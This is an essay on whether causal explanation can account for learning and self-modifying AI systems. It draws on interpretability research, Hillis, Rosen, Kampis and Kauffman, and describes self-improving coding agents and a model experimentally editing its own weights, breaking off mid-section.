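# Whether causal explanation still works for AI systems that learn and modify themselves

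## The argument and the ideas it depends on

We explain something causally when we identify what brought it about. For example, a clock stopped because a tooth broke off a wheel, and a planet stays in orbit because the Sun's gravity keeps bending its path. Some writers hold that causal explanation has a limit, and that it doesn't work for machines that learn and can keep changing themselves. If they are right, people who want to know why an AI system did something are asking for the wrong kind of answer.

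Suppose a language model (a program that writes text one small piece at a time) summarises a financial document and gets one line wrong. The developer can run the model again on the same document and store every multiplication and addition that led to the wrong word, but still cannot say why the model wrote it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a similar example in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He contrasts it with a food delivery app, which lets users tip the driver because a programmer put that function there. When a language model chooses one word over another, he writes, its makers "have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats this as the "strange paradox" of the field: researchers completely understand a network's arithmetic, but it is far from obvious how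 to get from there to an understanding of its behaviour.

### Networks, weights and training steps

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) gives the standard definition of a neural network, a mathematical function made of many small connected units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each one by a factor called a weight, adds up the results, passes the sum through a simple fixed function and sends the output to further neurons. People choose the architecture, meaning how many neurons there are, how they connect and which fixed function they use, but not the weights. A large language model has hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers.

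Training finds the weights. A toy network might have a single weight, set at 2, that multiplies its input. If the input is 3, the output is 6, but the correct answer in the training data is 9. A loss function measures the error; the squared loss here is (9 − 6)² = 9. The training algorithm, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in the weight would affect the loss. Here the slope is −2 × 3 × (9 − 6) = −18, so the algorithm increases the weight slightly to reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 2 + 0.01 × 18 = 2.18, the output rises to 6.54, and the loss falls to about 6.05. A real network begins with random weights and goes through an enormous number of these training steps, each of which adjusts a huge number of weights together. For a language model, the task at each step is to predict the next piece of some existing text.

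Nobody in this process picks the value 2.18 or decides what the weight is for. Amodei quotes his colleague Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the developer to a gardener who chooses the species, the water and the trellis but not the shape of the plant.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. Anthropic's researchers gave one of its models the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out Texas on the way, or it might have repeated a sentence from its training data. A person can't tell which from the raw arithmetic. To find out, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had to build a second, more readable model that imitated the first, and then tamper with the original to check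 their findings. They concluded that the model does work out Texas on the way, and that it also uses a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. They estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Stein and Raidl distinguish two things that may be opaque: the patterns a trained network uses to make its predictions, and how training produced its weights. Engineers with full access to the weights still face both problems, so neither is caused by companies keeping the weights secret.

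### Explaining and predicting

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, describe explanations as answers to why-questions. A prediction answers the question of what will happen. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim came close to saying that whoever can explain an event can also predict it, and vice versa. According to *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), they held that explanation and prediction share one logical structure, because each is a deduction of the event from general laws and the conditions of the case.

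The standard counterexample is a flagpole. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of 10 / tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres. The pole's height explains the shadow's length. The same formula lets us deduce the height just as reliably from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, but the shadow does not cause or explain the height. Shortening the pole would shorten the shadow, but when a higher sun shortens the shadow, the pole's height does not change.

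Prediction without explanation is common with AI models as well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. Anyone who had watched the trend could have predicted more goblins in the next model without knowing why. OpenAI had to investigate separately to find the cause, which it looked for among the many small incentives that shape a model's behaviour.

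Some founders of machine learning were content with prediction. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that the statistician Leo Breiman described the goal of algorithmic modelling as finding a function that predicts well, and that understanding was not one of Vladimir Vapnik's central aims either. Anyone who shares their aims would object to the faulty summary only because it is faulty.

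For those who do want a reason, it is worth being exact about why the stored arithmetic fails to provide one. It does let us deduce the output. Erasmus and colleagues, whose view Schuster and Boge discuss, take that to be enough: the configuration of the network plays the part of the law, the input supplies the conditions, and the output follows. Schuster and Boge doubt that a network's configuration is a law at all. They also draw on a trade-off that the philosopher Anders Søgaard described. A good explanation should match the network closely and should be small enough to take in, so the task is to find a description that minimises

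a × (mismatch with the network) + b × (size of the description),

where a and b express how much the person asking cares about each. The full record scores zero on mismatch and is hopeless on size. "The model was careless with figures" is pleasantly short and matches hardly anything inside the network. Where the right balance lies depends on who is asking: an engineer looking for a bug needs more detail than a customer who wants to know whether to trust the summary.

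A related debate is about whether scientists can learn about the world from networks they do not understand. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites Emily Sullivan's view that "link uncertainty" limits such understanding, rather than opacity itself. Link uncertainty is roughly a shortage of evidence connecting a model to what it models. Her view may well be right about black holes, but it leaves open how to explain the network itself.

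### Hillis's two essays

The clearest popular statement of the case against causal explanation is *The Enlightenment is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement*, a 2016 essay by Danny Hillis, an American computer scientist who pioneered massively parallel computers in the 1980s. It appeared in the Journal of Design and Science, and the Long Now Foundation has republished it. Hillis writes that people learned in the Enlightenment that nature follows laws, and that the laws that explained the planets also let them build the pendulum clock. He sees computers as the purest product of this outlook because they are fully deterministic. But then programmers wrote algorithms whose behaviour they could not foresee, and institutions grew beyond the control of the individuals in them. Hillis predicts that the "final blow" to the Enlightenment will come when people build machines with the power to learn, adapt,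 create and evolve. He expects progress to come from putting things together, rather than from taking them apart as it did before.

Hillis's best evidence is his own work on simulated evolution. In this technique, a computer generates many candidate designs, varies and recombines them, keeps the ones that perform best and repeats the process. Hillis (1990) used it in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* to look for small sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap operations that put numbers in order. In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview from October 2016, he recalled evolving sorting programs much more efficient than any he could write himself. He could see every line of their code but could not explain why they sorted numbers. The 2016 essay also describes simulated walking machines, some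 of which evolved to exploit a round-off error in the computer's arithmetic unit that the programmers did not know about.

Hillis concludes from cases like these that it may be hard to tell what a given line in an evolved program is for, and that the very idea of it having a specific purpose is "probably ill-formed". Engineered components have purposes because an engineer arranged them so that each does a job, whereas simulated evolution keeps whatever works without anyone assigning jobs to the parts.

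Hillis had gone further two years earlier. When the website Edge asked its contributors which scientific idea was ready for retirement, he nominated causation in *Cause and Effect* (2014, signed W. Daniel Hillis). He pointed out that Newton's equation F = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without marking any of them as the cause. We call force the cause because it is usually the one we can choose to apply. Causal explanation works for computers because engineers build logic gates so that inputs affect outputs and never the reverse. It breaks down where outputs also affect inputs, as in the chemistry of a cell, an economy or a mind.

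The idea spread, and NPR Illinois (2016) credits Hillis with the word "Entanglement" in a piece on complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman's book about technology too complex for anyone to understand. A similar idea appears in neuroscience, where The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* calls for a richer notion of cause than the mechanistic one when explaining brains.

### The argument in numbered premises

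Hillis made his case in essays and did not set it out as a proof. The version below is a reconstruction that combines steps he and others make in different places and states them more bluntly than they do.

1. **Causal explanation needs fixed parts and fixed laws.** A clock's gears stay gears, and the same mechanics governs them all day. The technical form of this premise concerns Newtonian explanation, which means explaining behaviour from a state space fixed in advance, an unchanging law of motion and a starting state; the theorists Robert Rosen and George Kampis argued that some systems, living ones above all, escape it.
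2. **A learning system rewrites its own parts and laws.** Learning changes the weights, and the weights determine how the network responds to anything. A system whose own operation changes the rules or parts that produce its later behaviour is a self-modifying system.
3. **The system's behaviour emerges, and nobody can derive it.** People who know the architecture, the data and the training algorithm still cannot work out on paper what the result will do. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, puts neural networks among the "emergent orders", which arise from human action without human design.
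4. **Nobody designed the parts, so they have no functions to state.** This is Hillis's point about the line of evolved code, carried over to the neurons and weights of a trained network.
5. **Any explanation expires when the system changes.** Whatever a researcher establishes about today's weights may be false of tomorrow's. Hillis only hints at this, when he describes Wikipedia as changing too fast for any one contributor to read.

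Therefore, people who want to understand such systems need another mode of understanding.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to imply that a learning system has no causal explanation. The other three rule out ways around that result. Under premise 3, the network's behaviour cannot be derived from the training rule, even though that rule stays the same. Under premise 4, the network's parts have no functions, so they cannot be explained in the way a physiologist explains a heart valve. Under premise 5, an explanation of the system as it stands today would be worthless by next month. A critic who rejects premise 1 therefore still has to answer the last three.

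Proposals for the other mode of understanding vary a good deal. In Web of Stories' *The Entanglement needs a different paradigm*, Hillis contrasts aiming a rocket at the Moon, which takes F = ma and an understanding of gravity, with growing a crop, which farmers have always done without knowing how plants work. He suggests nudging complicated systems that we cannot control. In *The limits of explainability*, Joi Ito, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, favors intuition and gives the example of an expert skier who cannot put into words what she does. Josh Batson, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, told MIT Technology Review, in remarks that Futurism repeats, that his kind of analysis is biological and "not like math or physics". But biologists routinely look for causes, so Batson's remark fits the conclusion much less well than Ito's does.

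### No causes, hidden causes, and causes too large to grasp

Writers on this subject often slide between three claims of very different strength.

The boldest claim is that self-modifying systems have no causes. Hillis comes close to this at the end of his 2014 essay, where he writes that causes and effects "do not exist in nature". But his argument applies to planets and apples as much as to learning machines, and he uses the computer as his example of where cause and effect come nearest to being real. The claim that AI systems in particular lack causes needs a further argument, which premises 1 and 2 are meant to supply.

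A more modest claim is that the causes exist but no one can find them. With brains or economies, the usual reason is poor access. Researchers can read and alter every number in a network, so the difficulty must have another source. One possibility is that there are too many places to look. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that it is often unclear whether to attribute a behaviour to single neurons, interactions between layers, the training process, the data or some mixture of these. Stein and Raidl suspect that part of the opacity of learning may be irreducible, because removing its sources would change how networks learn.

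The weakest claim is that researchers could find the causes and people still could not grasp them. The sorting programs illustrate this, since Hillis could see the whole program but had no explanation of it that a person could follow. He makes the same point about *C. elegans*, a roundworm with a few hundred neurons. Biologists have mapped its complete wiring but have not been able to explain how it works. Lindsey and colleagues report something similar about a language model, whose mechanisms they believe only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe faithfully.

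Different evidence bears on each claim. If changing one thing inside a network reliably changes its behavior, as when Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas with California and the model answered "Sacramento", it is hard to maintain that the network has no causes. The experiment does little to show that we can find those causes, since the method works on only a quarter of prompts. Even a complete list of causes would not count against the claim that humans can't grasp them unless the list were short enough to read.

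## Newtonian explanation and the systems said to escape it

The first premise, that causal explanation needs fixed parts and fixed laws, got its technical form from theorists who were thinking about living things. They had in mind the style of explanation that Newton gave physics. Stuart Kauffman and Andrea Roli (2023), in *Beyond the Newtonian Paradigm*, describe it as a procedure. A physicist picks the variables that matter, such as position and momentum, and writes equations for how they change. She also defines the state space, which is every combination of values that the variables could take. Then she solves the equations from the values at one moment to get the path that the system must follow. Kauffman and Roli insist that she must be able to define the state space in advance.

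This procedure is Newtonian explanation. The state space and the law stay fixed, so the trajectory follows from the starting state by mathematics alone. These writers therefore call the trajectory "entailed".

The state of a ball thrown straight up at 20 metres per second is a pair of numbers, its height and velocity, and the state space contains every such pair. By the law of motion, height changes at a rate equal to the velocity, and velocity falls by about 10 metres per second every second. Starting from height 0 and velocity 20, the height after t seconds is 20t − 5t². We can therefore calculate, without watching the ball, that it is 15 metres up and still rising after one second, stops at 20 metres after two, and is back in the thrower's hand after four.

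The mathematical biologist Robert Rosen (1985), in *On Information and Complexity*, traces the split between states and laws through all of modern science. He points out that the line between them can move. For example, the ball's law uses the number 10 for the strength of gravity. We could add that number to the state as a third variable whose rate of change is zero, and the mathematics would give the same result.

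A parameter that changes over time can also be treated as part of the system's state. A rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the same thrust accelerates it more and more. Someone who tracked only its height and velocity would think the rocket was changing its own law of motion in flight. If we add mass to the state, with a rule for how fast the fuel burns, the law is constant again. A system whose rule changes therefore escapes Newtonian explanation only if nobody could write the change down as a further variable with its own law.

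### Rosen on organisms

Rosen thought that such changes exist, and in 1985 he argued for them from the mathematics of rates. Suppose that two chemicals, in amounts x and y, affect how fast a flask produces x. If production follows a rate law f(x, y), the slopes of f tell us how much a little extra x or a little extra y would speed it up. The effect of y on the first slope must equal the effect of x on the second. For f = xy, the slopes are y and x, and both effects equal 1. If the slopes were y and 2x, the effects would be 1 and 2, so no rate law could have produced them.

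Arbitrarily chosen slopes almost always fail this test. Rosen concluded that systems with rate laws are a small special class within a much larger class. He called the rest complex systems and held that they have no permanently fixed set of states.

The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that such systems are conceivable. A chemist whose measured slopes did not fit together would first suspect that she had left out a variable. Rosen knew this, and gave the example of Neptune, which astronomers found because Uranus strayed from its predicted path. He contrasted this with Mercury's orbit, which nobody could explain until general relativity replaced Newton's theory. But Rosen himself held that relativity kept the split between states and laws, so Mercury is a poor example of a system that escapes that split. He also accepted that a Newtonian model can approximate a complex system locally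 and for a time, as flat maps can cover a globe piece by piece, if scientists replace each model when it fails.

His better-known argument starts from Aristotle, who distinguished four kinds of cause. A house has a material cause (its bricks), a formal cause (its plan), an efficient cause (the builders) and a final cause (shelter). Rosen matched the first three to parts of a Newtonian explanation. The starting state is the material cause, the constants that define the kind of system are the formal cause, and the operation of the law on the starting state is the efficient cause. Final causes have no place in the scheme. He thought Newtonian explanation works only if we can treat the other three causes separately.

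In his 1991 book *Life Itself*, Rosen defined an organism as a system "closed to efficient causation". Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues explain in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (2010) that, in biological terms, this means an organism has to make its own catalysts, the substances that drive its chemistry. Unlike a factory, which buys its machines from other factories, a cell builds the enzymes that build its enzymes. Big Think gives the example of a cell's membrane, which keeps the cell alive by controlling which molecules get in. Only a living cell can build and maintain a membrane.

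Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) count Rosen's definition among the most prominent theoretical attempts to characterise life, and Cárdenas and colleagues regard the closure itself as uncontroversial. The dispute is over Rosen's deduction from it that an organism is not a machine and cannot be simulated by a computer.

### The dispute over Rosen's proof

*A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (2006), by two of Rosen's critics, Chu and Ho, sets out his proof more plainly than he did. It begins with a component f that turns raw materials A into products B. Because f wears out, a second component, Φ, must rebuild it from B. But Φ wears out too, and adding a repairer for each repairer would never end. Rosen therefore had f also make Φ from B, so that the system makes everything it needs except its raw materials.

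Suppose this system were a machine, in Rosen's sense of something that a list of states describes completely. If some of f's states make B and others make Φ, then f is really two components. Each needs its own repairer, so Φ has to split too, which leaves one of its halves with nothing to rebuild it. The same states might instead do both jobs, but Rosen ruled this out because he believed that every function in a machine belongs to a part of its own. He concluded that the system could not be a machine.

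Chu and Ho reply that even in an ordinary machine, whether a part has a function depends on the rest of the system. They imagine a grid of cells in a computer, each of which changes according to the cells around it. A machine runs in one half of the grid, where each cell does part of its work, and the other half is idle. If the machine is moved to the other half, leaving the first half idle, a cell in the first half still has a state but no longer does any work. If they are right, Rosen's proof does not establish a difference between machines and organisms.

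Louie, a defender of Rosen, declared this criticism "null and void", and Chu and Ho answered him in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines* (2007). One of Louie's complaints was that Rosen never called artificial life impossible but only held that life is noncomputable. Chu and Ho explained that they had meant artificial life in computers, and agreed that Rosen's results probably have no bearing on attempts to build life from chemicals. In another paper, *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007), they wrote that nobody had yet produced a convincing living system in a computer, and that nobody had a hard argument that it was impossible.

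Chu and Ho seem to be right about the step they attack. A computer's processor uses the same circuits to run a program and to copy that program to a disk, and nobody thinks this stops it from being a machine. The circle in Rosen's diagram also looks less strange once we consider when each part exists. Today's f makes the Φ that will make tomorrow's f, so nothing has to produce itself. This shows that Rosen did not rule out simulating an organism on a computer, but it doesn't prove that a computer can do it.

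### Kampis and rules that make new rules

The Hungarian theorist George Kampis came to similar conclusions by a different route. His *Computability, Self-Reference, and Self-Amendment* uses the game Nomic, which Peter Suber invented to study how legal systems amend themselves. A move is a proposal to change one of the rules. The players vote on it, and they can change the voting rules too. Suber's starting set has 29 rules, some of them harder to change than the rest, as a constitution is harder to change than a statute. Players could turn the game into Monopoly by voting in a board, dice and cards, then repealing every rule about changing rules.

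Systems that modify themselves can also make it unclear which of their rules applies. Suppose one chamber of voters decides that a second chamber now needs a 6–3 majority instead of 5–4, and the second chamber must approve the change. The second chamber votes 5–4 against it. It is unclear whether the change has been rejected, because the vote is enough under the old rule but not under the new one.

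In Nomic, the players make the changes. Kampis asks whether a set of rules could prescribe all its own later transformations without players. He believes that something close to this exists in nature, in what he calls component-systems. These systems produce components that act on one another to produce further components, as large molecules do in a chemical soup. Kampis takes the idea of a "privileged zero" from the biochemist Otto Rössler. A substance that the system has never made is not yet part of the system at all, rather than a part whose amount is zero, like the contents of an empty tank.

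If that is right, nobody can write down the state space at the start. Kampis proposes describing such a system one moment at a time and assembling the set of its states only at the end.

Kampis's main biological example is a virus called φX174, in which a single stretch of DNA can code for more than one protein. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so the result depends on where they start. The letters ATGCATGCA give ATG, CAT, GCA from the first letter, but TGC, ATG from the second. Each way of grouping the letters is called a reading frame. The infected cell's chemistry determines which frames are used, and the resulting proteins affect that chemistry. He argues that an ordinary computer is different because its designers fixed how it reads its stored symbols, whereas in a cell any new molecule might give old DNA a new meaning, so we can never know how many meanings there are.

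The virus supports only part of Kampis's argument. It shows that one stretch of DNA can be read in several ways, but a computer could easily store several readings and a rule for switching between them. Kampis expected this objection and answered that any fixed set of reading frames leaves out the next one, and that real chemistry always has a next one. But he offers this as something we may agree to, and one virus with a few overlapping genes cannot establish it.

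### The level that stays fixed

Kampis does not count programs that rewrite themselves among the systems that escape, and he explains why in some detail. He starts with recursive programs, in which each operation depends on the result of the one before. They might seem to shape themselves as they run, but each finite one has an equivalent program that is a fixed sequence of steps. He then turns to languages such as LISP, in which a program can edit its own text while it is running. A small program of this sort might have three lines:

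1. Add 1 to the total.
2. Increase the number in line 1 by 1.
3. Go back to line 1.

Starting from a total of 0, the program adds 1, changes its first line to "add 2", adds 2, changes the line to "add 3", and so on. The total goes 1, 3, 6, 10. The program rewrites itself, but its lines are read and carried out by an interpreter, a separate program that translates each instruction into machine operations and treats the word "add" the same way on every pass. We could also describe the program as Rosen described the ball, with a state consisting of the total T and the number n in line 1, and one unchanging law that turns (T, n) into (T + n, n + 1).

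One could try to get round this with a cleverer language that also alters its own interpreter. Kampis argues that the program might go on to change the operating system, but in the end it reaches the processor, hardware that carries out instructions in the way its makers built it to. Some level has to stay unchanged, he writes, "or the whole building collapses into nonsense". Without it we could not write or run a program at all. This is the fixed level of a self-modifying system, the part that carries out the changes.

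Kampis therefore calls this kind of self-modification partial. He argues that an algorithm can never achieve the complete kind because its software is separate from its hardware. On his account, a cell has no such separation, because the molecules that carry the instructions and the molecules that read them belong to the same chemistry and can change one another.

### Circles that unwind in time

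Kampis also argues that ordinary causes can produce self-reference, a point that people who cite him against causal explanation tend to overlook. The sentence "This sentence is false" seems to defy ordinary causation because it acts on itself, but two people can produce the same effect in two steps. One announces that the next sentence will have a certain name, and the other then says that the sentence with that name is false. Both acts have ordinary causes, and the paradox arises only in our summary of the two together.

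The same goes for reproduction. When a bacterium reproduces, A produces B, and B is the same as A. This sounds absurd when stated as "A produces A", because A would have to exist before it was produced. Kampis concludes that we can unfold any closed self-definition into a series of ordinary definitions, one after another in time. His component-systems are causal, as he says repeatedly, but he denies that anyone can state all their rules beforehand.

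### Objections to Kampis

An obvious reply to Kampis is that chemistry has fixed laws of combination, so we could take every possible component as given from the start. Cliff Joslyn discusses this reply in a review of Kampis's 1991 book, *Self-Modifying Systems in Biology and Cognitive Science*. We might define a "universal library" of all possible genomes or all possible sentences, and evolution would then produce only what the library already contained.

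Such a library is easy to define but too large to search. Ordinary proteins use 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins 200 units long. Kampis argues that describing a component takes about as much information as making it, so a model saves no work and we have to let the system run. He adds that no library could list all the properties its items would have in combination. Joslyn agrees with the conclusion but thinks Kampis would do better to grant that the library exists in principle and argue that it is useless in practice. That would be a real retreat, because a system whose state space is too large to search still has a state space, so its definition alone does not put it beyond Newtonian explanation.

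Ben Goertzel (1994), in *Self-Generating Systems*, admires Kampis's picture but rejects his claim that component-systems are uncomputable. Kampis had defined them by three properties. They have a finite stock of permanent building blocks, an open-ended variety of components made from those blocks, and processes able to bring about every admissible component. Kampis's own comparison is with LEGO, if we imagine LEGO structures that assemble and dismantle one another. Goertzel observes that we could number all the structures in binary and treat each number as a program that acts on the others. An ordinary computer could run this world, though its rules might never reach some of the structures. If the computer makes occasional random errors, every structure has at least a tiny chance of appearing, and the third property holds. (He may even concede too much here, since a program that simply counted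 upwards in binary would reach every structure sooner or later.)

Goertzel also imagines a robot that keeps rebuilding itself using slightly inaccurate arms. Nobody could predict what it would look like in fifty years, yet only its program and chance determine the result. In his book, Kampis distinguishes self-building robots from component-systems on the grounds that a robot's software is complete from the beginning and stored somewhere, while the "algorithm" of a component-system is not stored complete anywhere. Goertzel replies that Kampis never defines component-systems precisely enough to test this claim.

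He offers a formal alternative. One of his examples has three components, f, g and h, and a fixed table that gives the result of each action. For instance, f acting on g makes f, and g acting on f makes h. If the system starts with only f and g, h appears after one round, even though the table has not changed.

We can predict only the probabilities of the different trajectories a computer with random errors might follow, so Goertzel has not restored exact prediction. But Kauffman and Roli's definition of the Newtonian paradigm includes probabilistic laws and covers quantum theory, so by their standard it covers Goertzel's machine too.

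### Kauffman on possibilities nobody can list

Kauffman and Roli's own argument concerns evolution and the functions of biological parts. They define the function of a part as those of its effects that help to sustain the whole organism, so a heart's function is to pump blood, not to jiggle the fluid around it. As organisms evolve, old parts keep gaining new functions. Feathers provided insulation before they were used for flight. Palaeontologists believe that the swim bladder, which fish use to maintain their depth, began when water got into the lungs of some ancient fish. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live in them, although natural selection had not shaped them for that purpose.

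New functions bring new variables. Blood pressure, for example, describes an animal with a heart but not a bacterium. To fix the state space of evolution in advance, we would need a list of every function that any part could ever come to have, and Kauffman and Roli argue that no such list exists. Their example is a screwdriver, which can open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear fish, and the owner can rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. In 1690 nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection. Nor can we deduce one use of an object from another. We could know that an engine block makes a good paperweight without being able to infer that it will crack coconuts.

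They also claim that set theory does not apply to such uses, because nobody can prove that two unlistable collections are the same. Without set theory, they say, we lose numbers and equations too. This seems to go too far, because mathematicians reason about sets that nobody can list, such as the real numbers, and the axiom that defines when two sets are identical does not require that anyone be able to check. The narrower claim that we have no way today of writing equations for functions nobody has yet thought of is more persuasive.

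In any case, Kauffman and Roli soon return to numbers themselves. They describe a model of how the number of things in the world grows when people or organisms combine old things into new ones. If there are M things now, the expected number of new ones at the next step is

αM + α²(number of pairs) + α³(number of triples) + …,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that makes larger combinations less likely to work. The sum comes to (1 + α)ᴹ − 1. With α at 0.1 and 10 things to begin with, there are about 20 after four steps, 67 after seven and 666 after eight. The ninth step gives more than 10²⁷.

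The same model predicts that descendants are spread unevenly among inventions, following a curve with a slope between −1.1 and −1.35. Kauffman and Roli report a slope of −1.30 for three million American patents. The model cannot predict what anyone will invent, but if it is right, the pace and pattern of novelty are partly predictable.

They also concede that all of physics applies to life as it exists now. An ecologist can write equations for the species in a lake, and these should hold until the species gain or lose features that the equations depend on.

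### Prediction beforehand, explanation afterwards

Rosen himself distinguishes prediction, which reasons from cause to effect, from explanation, which reasons from an effect back to its cause. Kauffman and Roli deny that anyone could have predicted the swim bladder, but they explain it causally, by water in a lung and natural selection. Joslyn similarly holds that Kampis's systems may be causal without being predictable, since a system can do the same thing every time even if nobody could have said what it would do before seeing it once.

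So the theorists who gave the first premise its technical form do not support it as it stands. If their arguments are sound, some systems have no state space that we can fix in advance, so we cannot deduce their future from laws and a starting state. How much an explanation loses when prediction fails is a separate question, which also arises for chaotic systems.

The arguments also concern chemistry and life, and anyone extending them to AI has to deal with Kampis's fixed level. A program that runs on a processor it cannot alter is only partly self-modifying by his test, however thoroughly it rewrites itself. Training a neural network changes its weights, but the training program and the chips can stay the same. Even a robot that rebuilt its own hardware would fail his test if its software were complete from the start.

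Kauffman and Roli's argument has no such restriction. It applies to any object that someone might find a new use for, so it cannot single out machines that learn. Nobody can list everything that people will do with a language model or a screwdriver, yet we can explain how a screwdriver turns a screw.

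## What self-modifying AI systems change and what stays fixed

The argument's second premise was that a learning system rewrites its own parts and laws. "Self-modifying" can describe both a chatbot that picks up a new word during a conversation and a program that edits its own source code, but the premise is much more plausible for the program. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) sorts such cases by distinguishing a system's rules, the mechanisms that change the rules, and the criteria for deciding which changes to keep. In the toy network described earlier, a training step changed the rule (the weight) but not the mechanism (gradient descent) or the criterion (the squared loss).

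Koch ranks changes by depth. A change to a low-level rule, such as that weight, is local. A change to how the system learns or controls its behaviour is structural. The deepest change is to the criterion. One of his examples is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour until the examiner, without warning, starts marking that as wrong. Someone who then switches to sorting by shape has changed more than the strength of one habit.

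Whether a system modifies itself depends on where we draw its boundary. A model does not modify itself when an outside program trains it, but the model and the program together do. Koch warns that widening the boundary changes which system we are describing, without making the model itself more self-modifying. He also distinguishes blind changes from reflexive ones. A change is reflexive if the system's own representation of what it is changing helps to cause the change. Ordinary gradient descent is blind because it changes the weights without the network representing them.

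### Prompts and outside training

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a "blick" is a red cup and asks for a story about one. The model uses the word correctly for the rest of the conversation, but the definition doesn't carry over to a new one. This is called in-context learning, and it changes the network's input and the numbers passing through it, but not its weights. For Koch, a change of state does not by itself change how the system is organised, just as a thrown ball's height changes while the law governing its motion stays the same.

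Researchers can also train a network so that its temporary activity works as a second learning procedure, which adapts to each new task without changing the weights. Koch counts this as a local change at most, as long as the procedure stays the same while it runs.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, makes lasting changes to the model's weights. The developers, rather than the model itself, make these changes. They choose the data and the loss function, and their software carries out the updates. The same is true when people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind they prefer.

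### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary software around the model that holds its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) represents the agent at generation t as a pair (θ, Σₜ), where θ is the model's weights and Σₜ is the scaffold. The agents in the paper rewrite their scaffolds from one generation to the next, but their weights never change, so θ has no subscript.

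The best known of these is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of proofs. It keeps an archive of earlier versions of the agent and uses benchmark scores to help choose which one to modify next. Koch treats this as a structural change, because the agent rewrites the code that does the improving, but notes that the selection criteria still come from outside.

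Other systems vary the scheme. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates each version by how well its descendants do. Hyperagents put the code that solves tasks and the code that improves the agent into one editable program, so the system can also change how it improves itself. According to Ren and colleagues, all of these still rely on task results to guide the search.

Their own system, ELITE, does not use such results. In each generation, the language model reads the agent's code, proposes several improvements and builds each one separately on a copy of the same parent. It then compares the resulting programs, identifies which changes duplicate or obstruct one another, and rewrites a compatible set as a single new version. A fixed set of checks confirms that the program runs and keeps the interfaces it needs, but doesn't measure how good the program is.

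On 60 software engineering tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, so ELITE trailed the better of them by fewer than two tasks. It finished 8.8 times faster than the Darwin Gödel Machine. But performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the checks, so the agent still needed a part that it could not rewrite, even though it could do without a score to aim at.

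Ren and colleagues also mention RQGM, a system that revises its evaluation criteria during the search. This is close to the deepest kind of change Koch describes, for which he finds no uncontroversial example among current AI systems. He also explains why such cases are hard to establish. Suppose an agent scores itself by tasks solved per hour and considers switching to tasks solved per dollar. If it chooses to switch based on the old score, the old criterion still governs its decision. If it uses some other criterion, that one must stay fixed while the agent decides. That criterion may change later, but the agent will then need another standard to judge the change.

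### Models that write their own training data

Some models influence their own training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, SEAL, in which a language model writes its own training examples and chooses some of the settings for the update. The model first learns to write helpful examples through reinforcement learning (training by reward). It might, for instance, turn a passage into questions and answers. Gradient descent then trains the model on what it wrote.

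The model chooses its training material, but a training algorithm that it did not write determines how that material changes its weights. Earlier systems trained a model on its own correct reasoning, or on its own judgements about which of two answers was better. The second method also lets the model set part of the standard of success, though people decided that its judgements should count.

### A model that edits its own weights

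Fan and colleagues removed the training algorithm. They asked versions of the open model Qwen3.5 with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights to get better at maths by editing themselves. Each session began with the model's graded answers to practice problems. The model could then run up to 200 pieces of Python code that read or replaced its weights. It could also run the network up to 20 times to answer problems or look at its hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next.

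The software blocked gradients and optimisers, so every new value had to come from code the model wrote. It also blocked edits to the network's input and output stages, and edits that only multiplied a whole matrix by one number. The model doing the reasoning kept its original weights throughout the session, and the edits went into a separate version. In tests of an edit, both versions answered the same problems with the same random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. Repeated runs of one model still did not always match, so the researchers compared averages over many answers.

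The 27-billion model mostly lost marks by failing to stop. On one problem it repeated a single sentence 549 times, until it hit the limit of 16,384 tokens (pieces of words). Nearly all the answers that it finished were right. In the first series of sessions, it looked for the cause by comparing its hidden states on 20 answers that finished and 20 that ran out of tokens. It took the difference between the two averages as a direction u, and weakened that direction in two matrices of layer 8:

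W → W − 0.05 uuᵀW.

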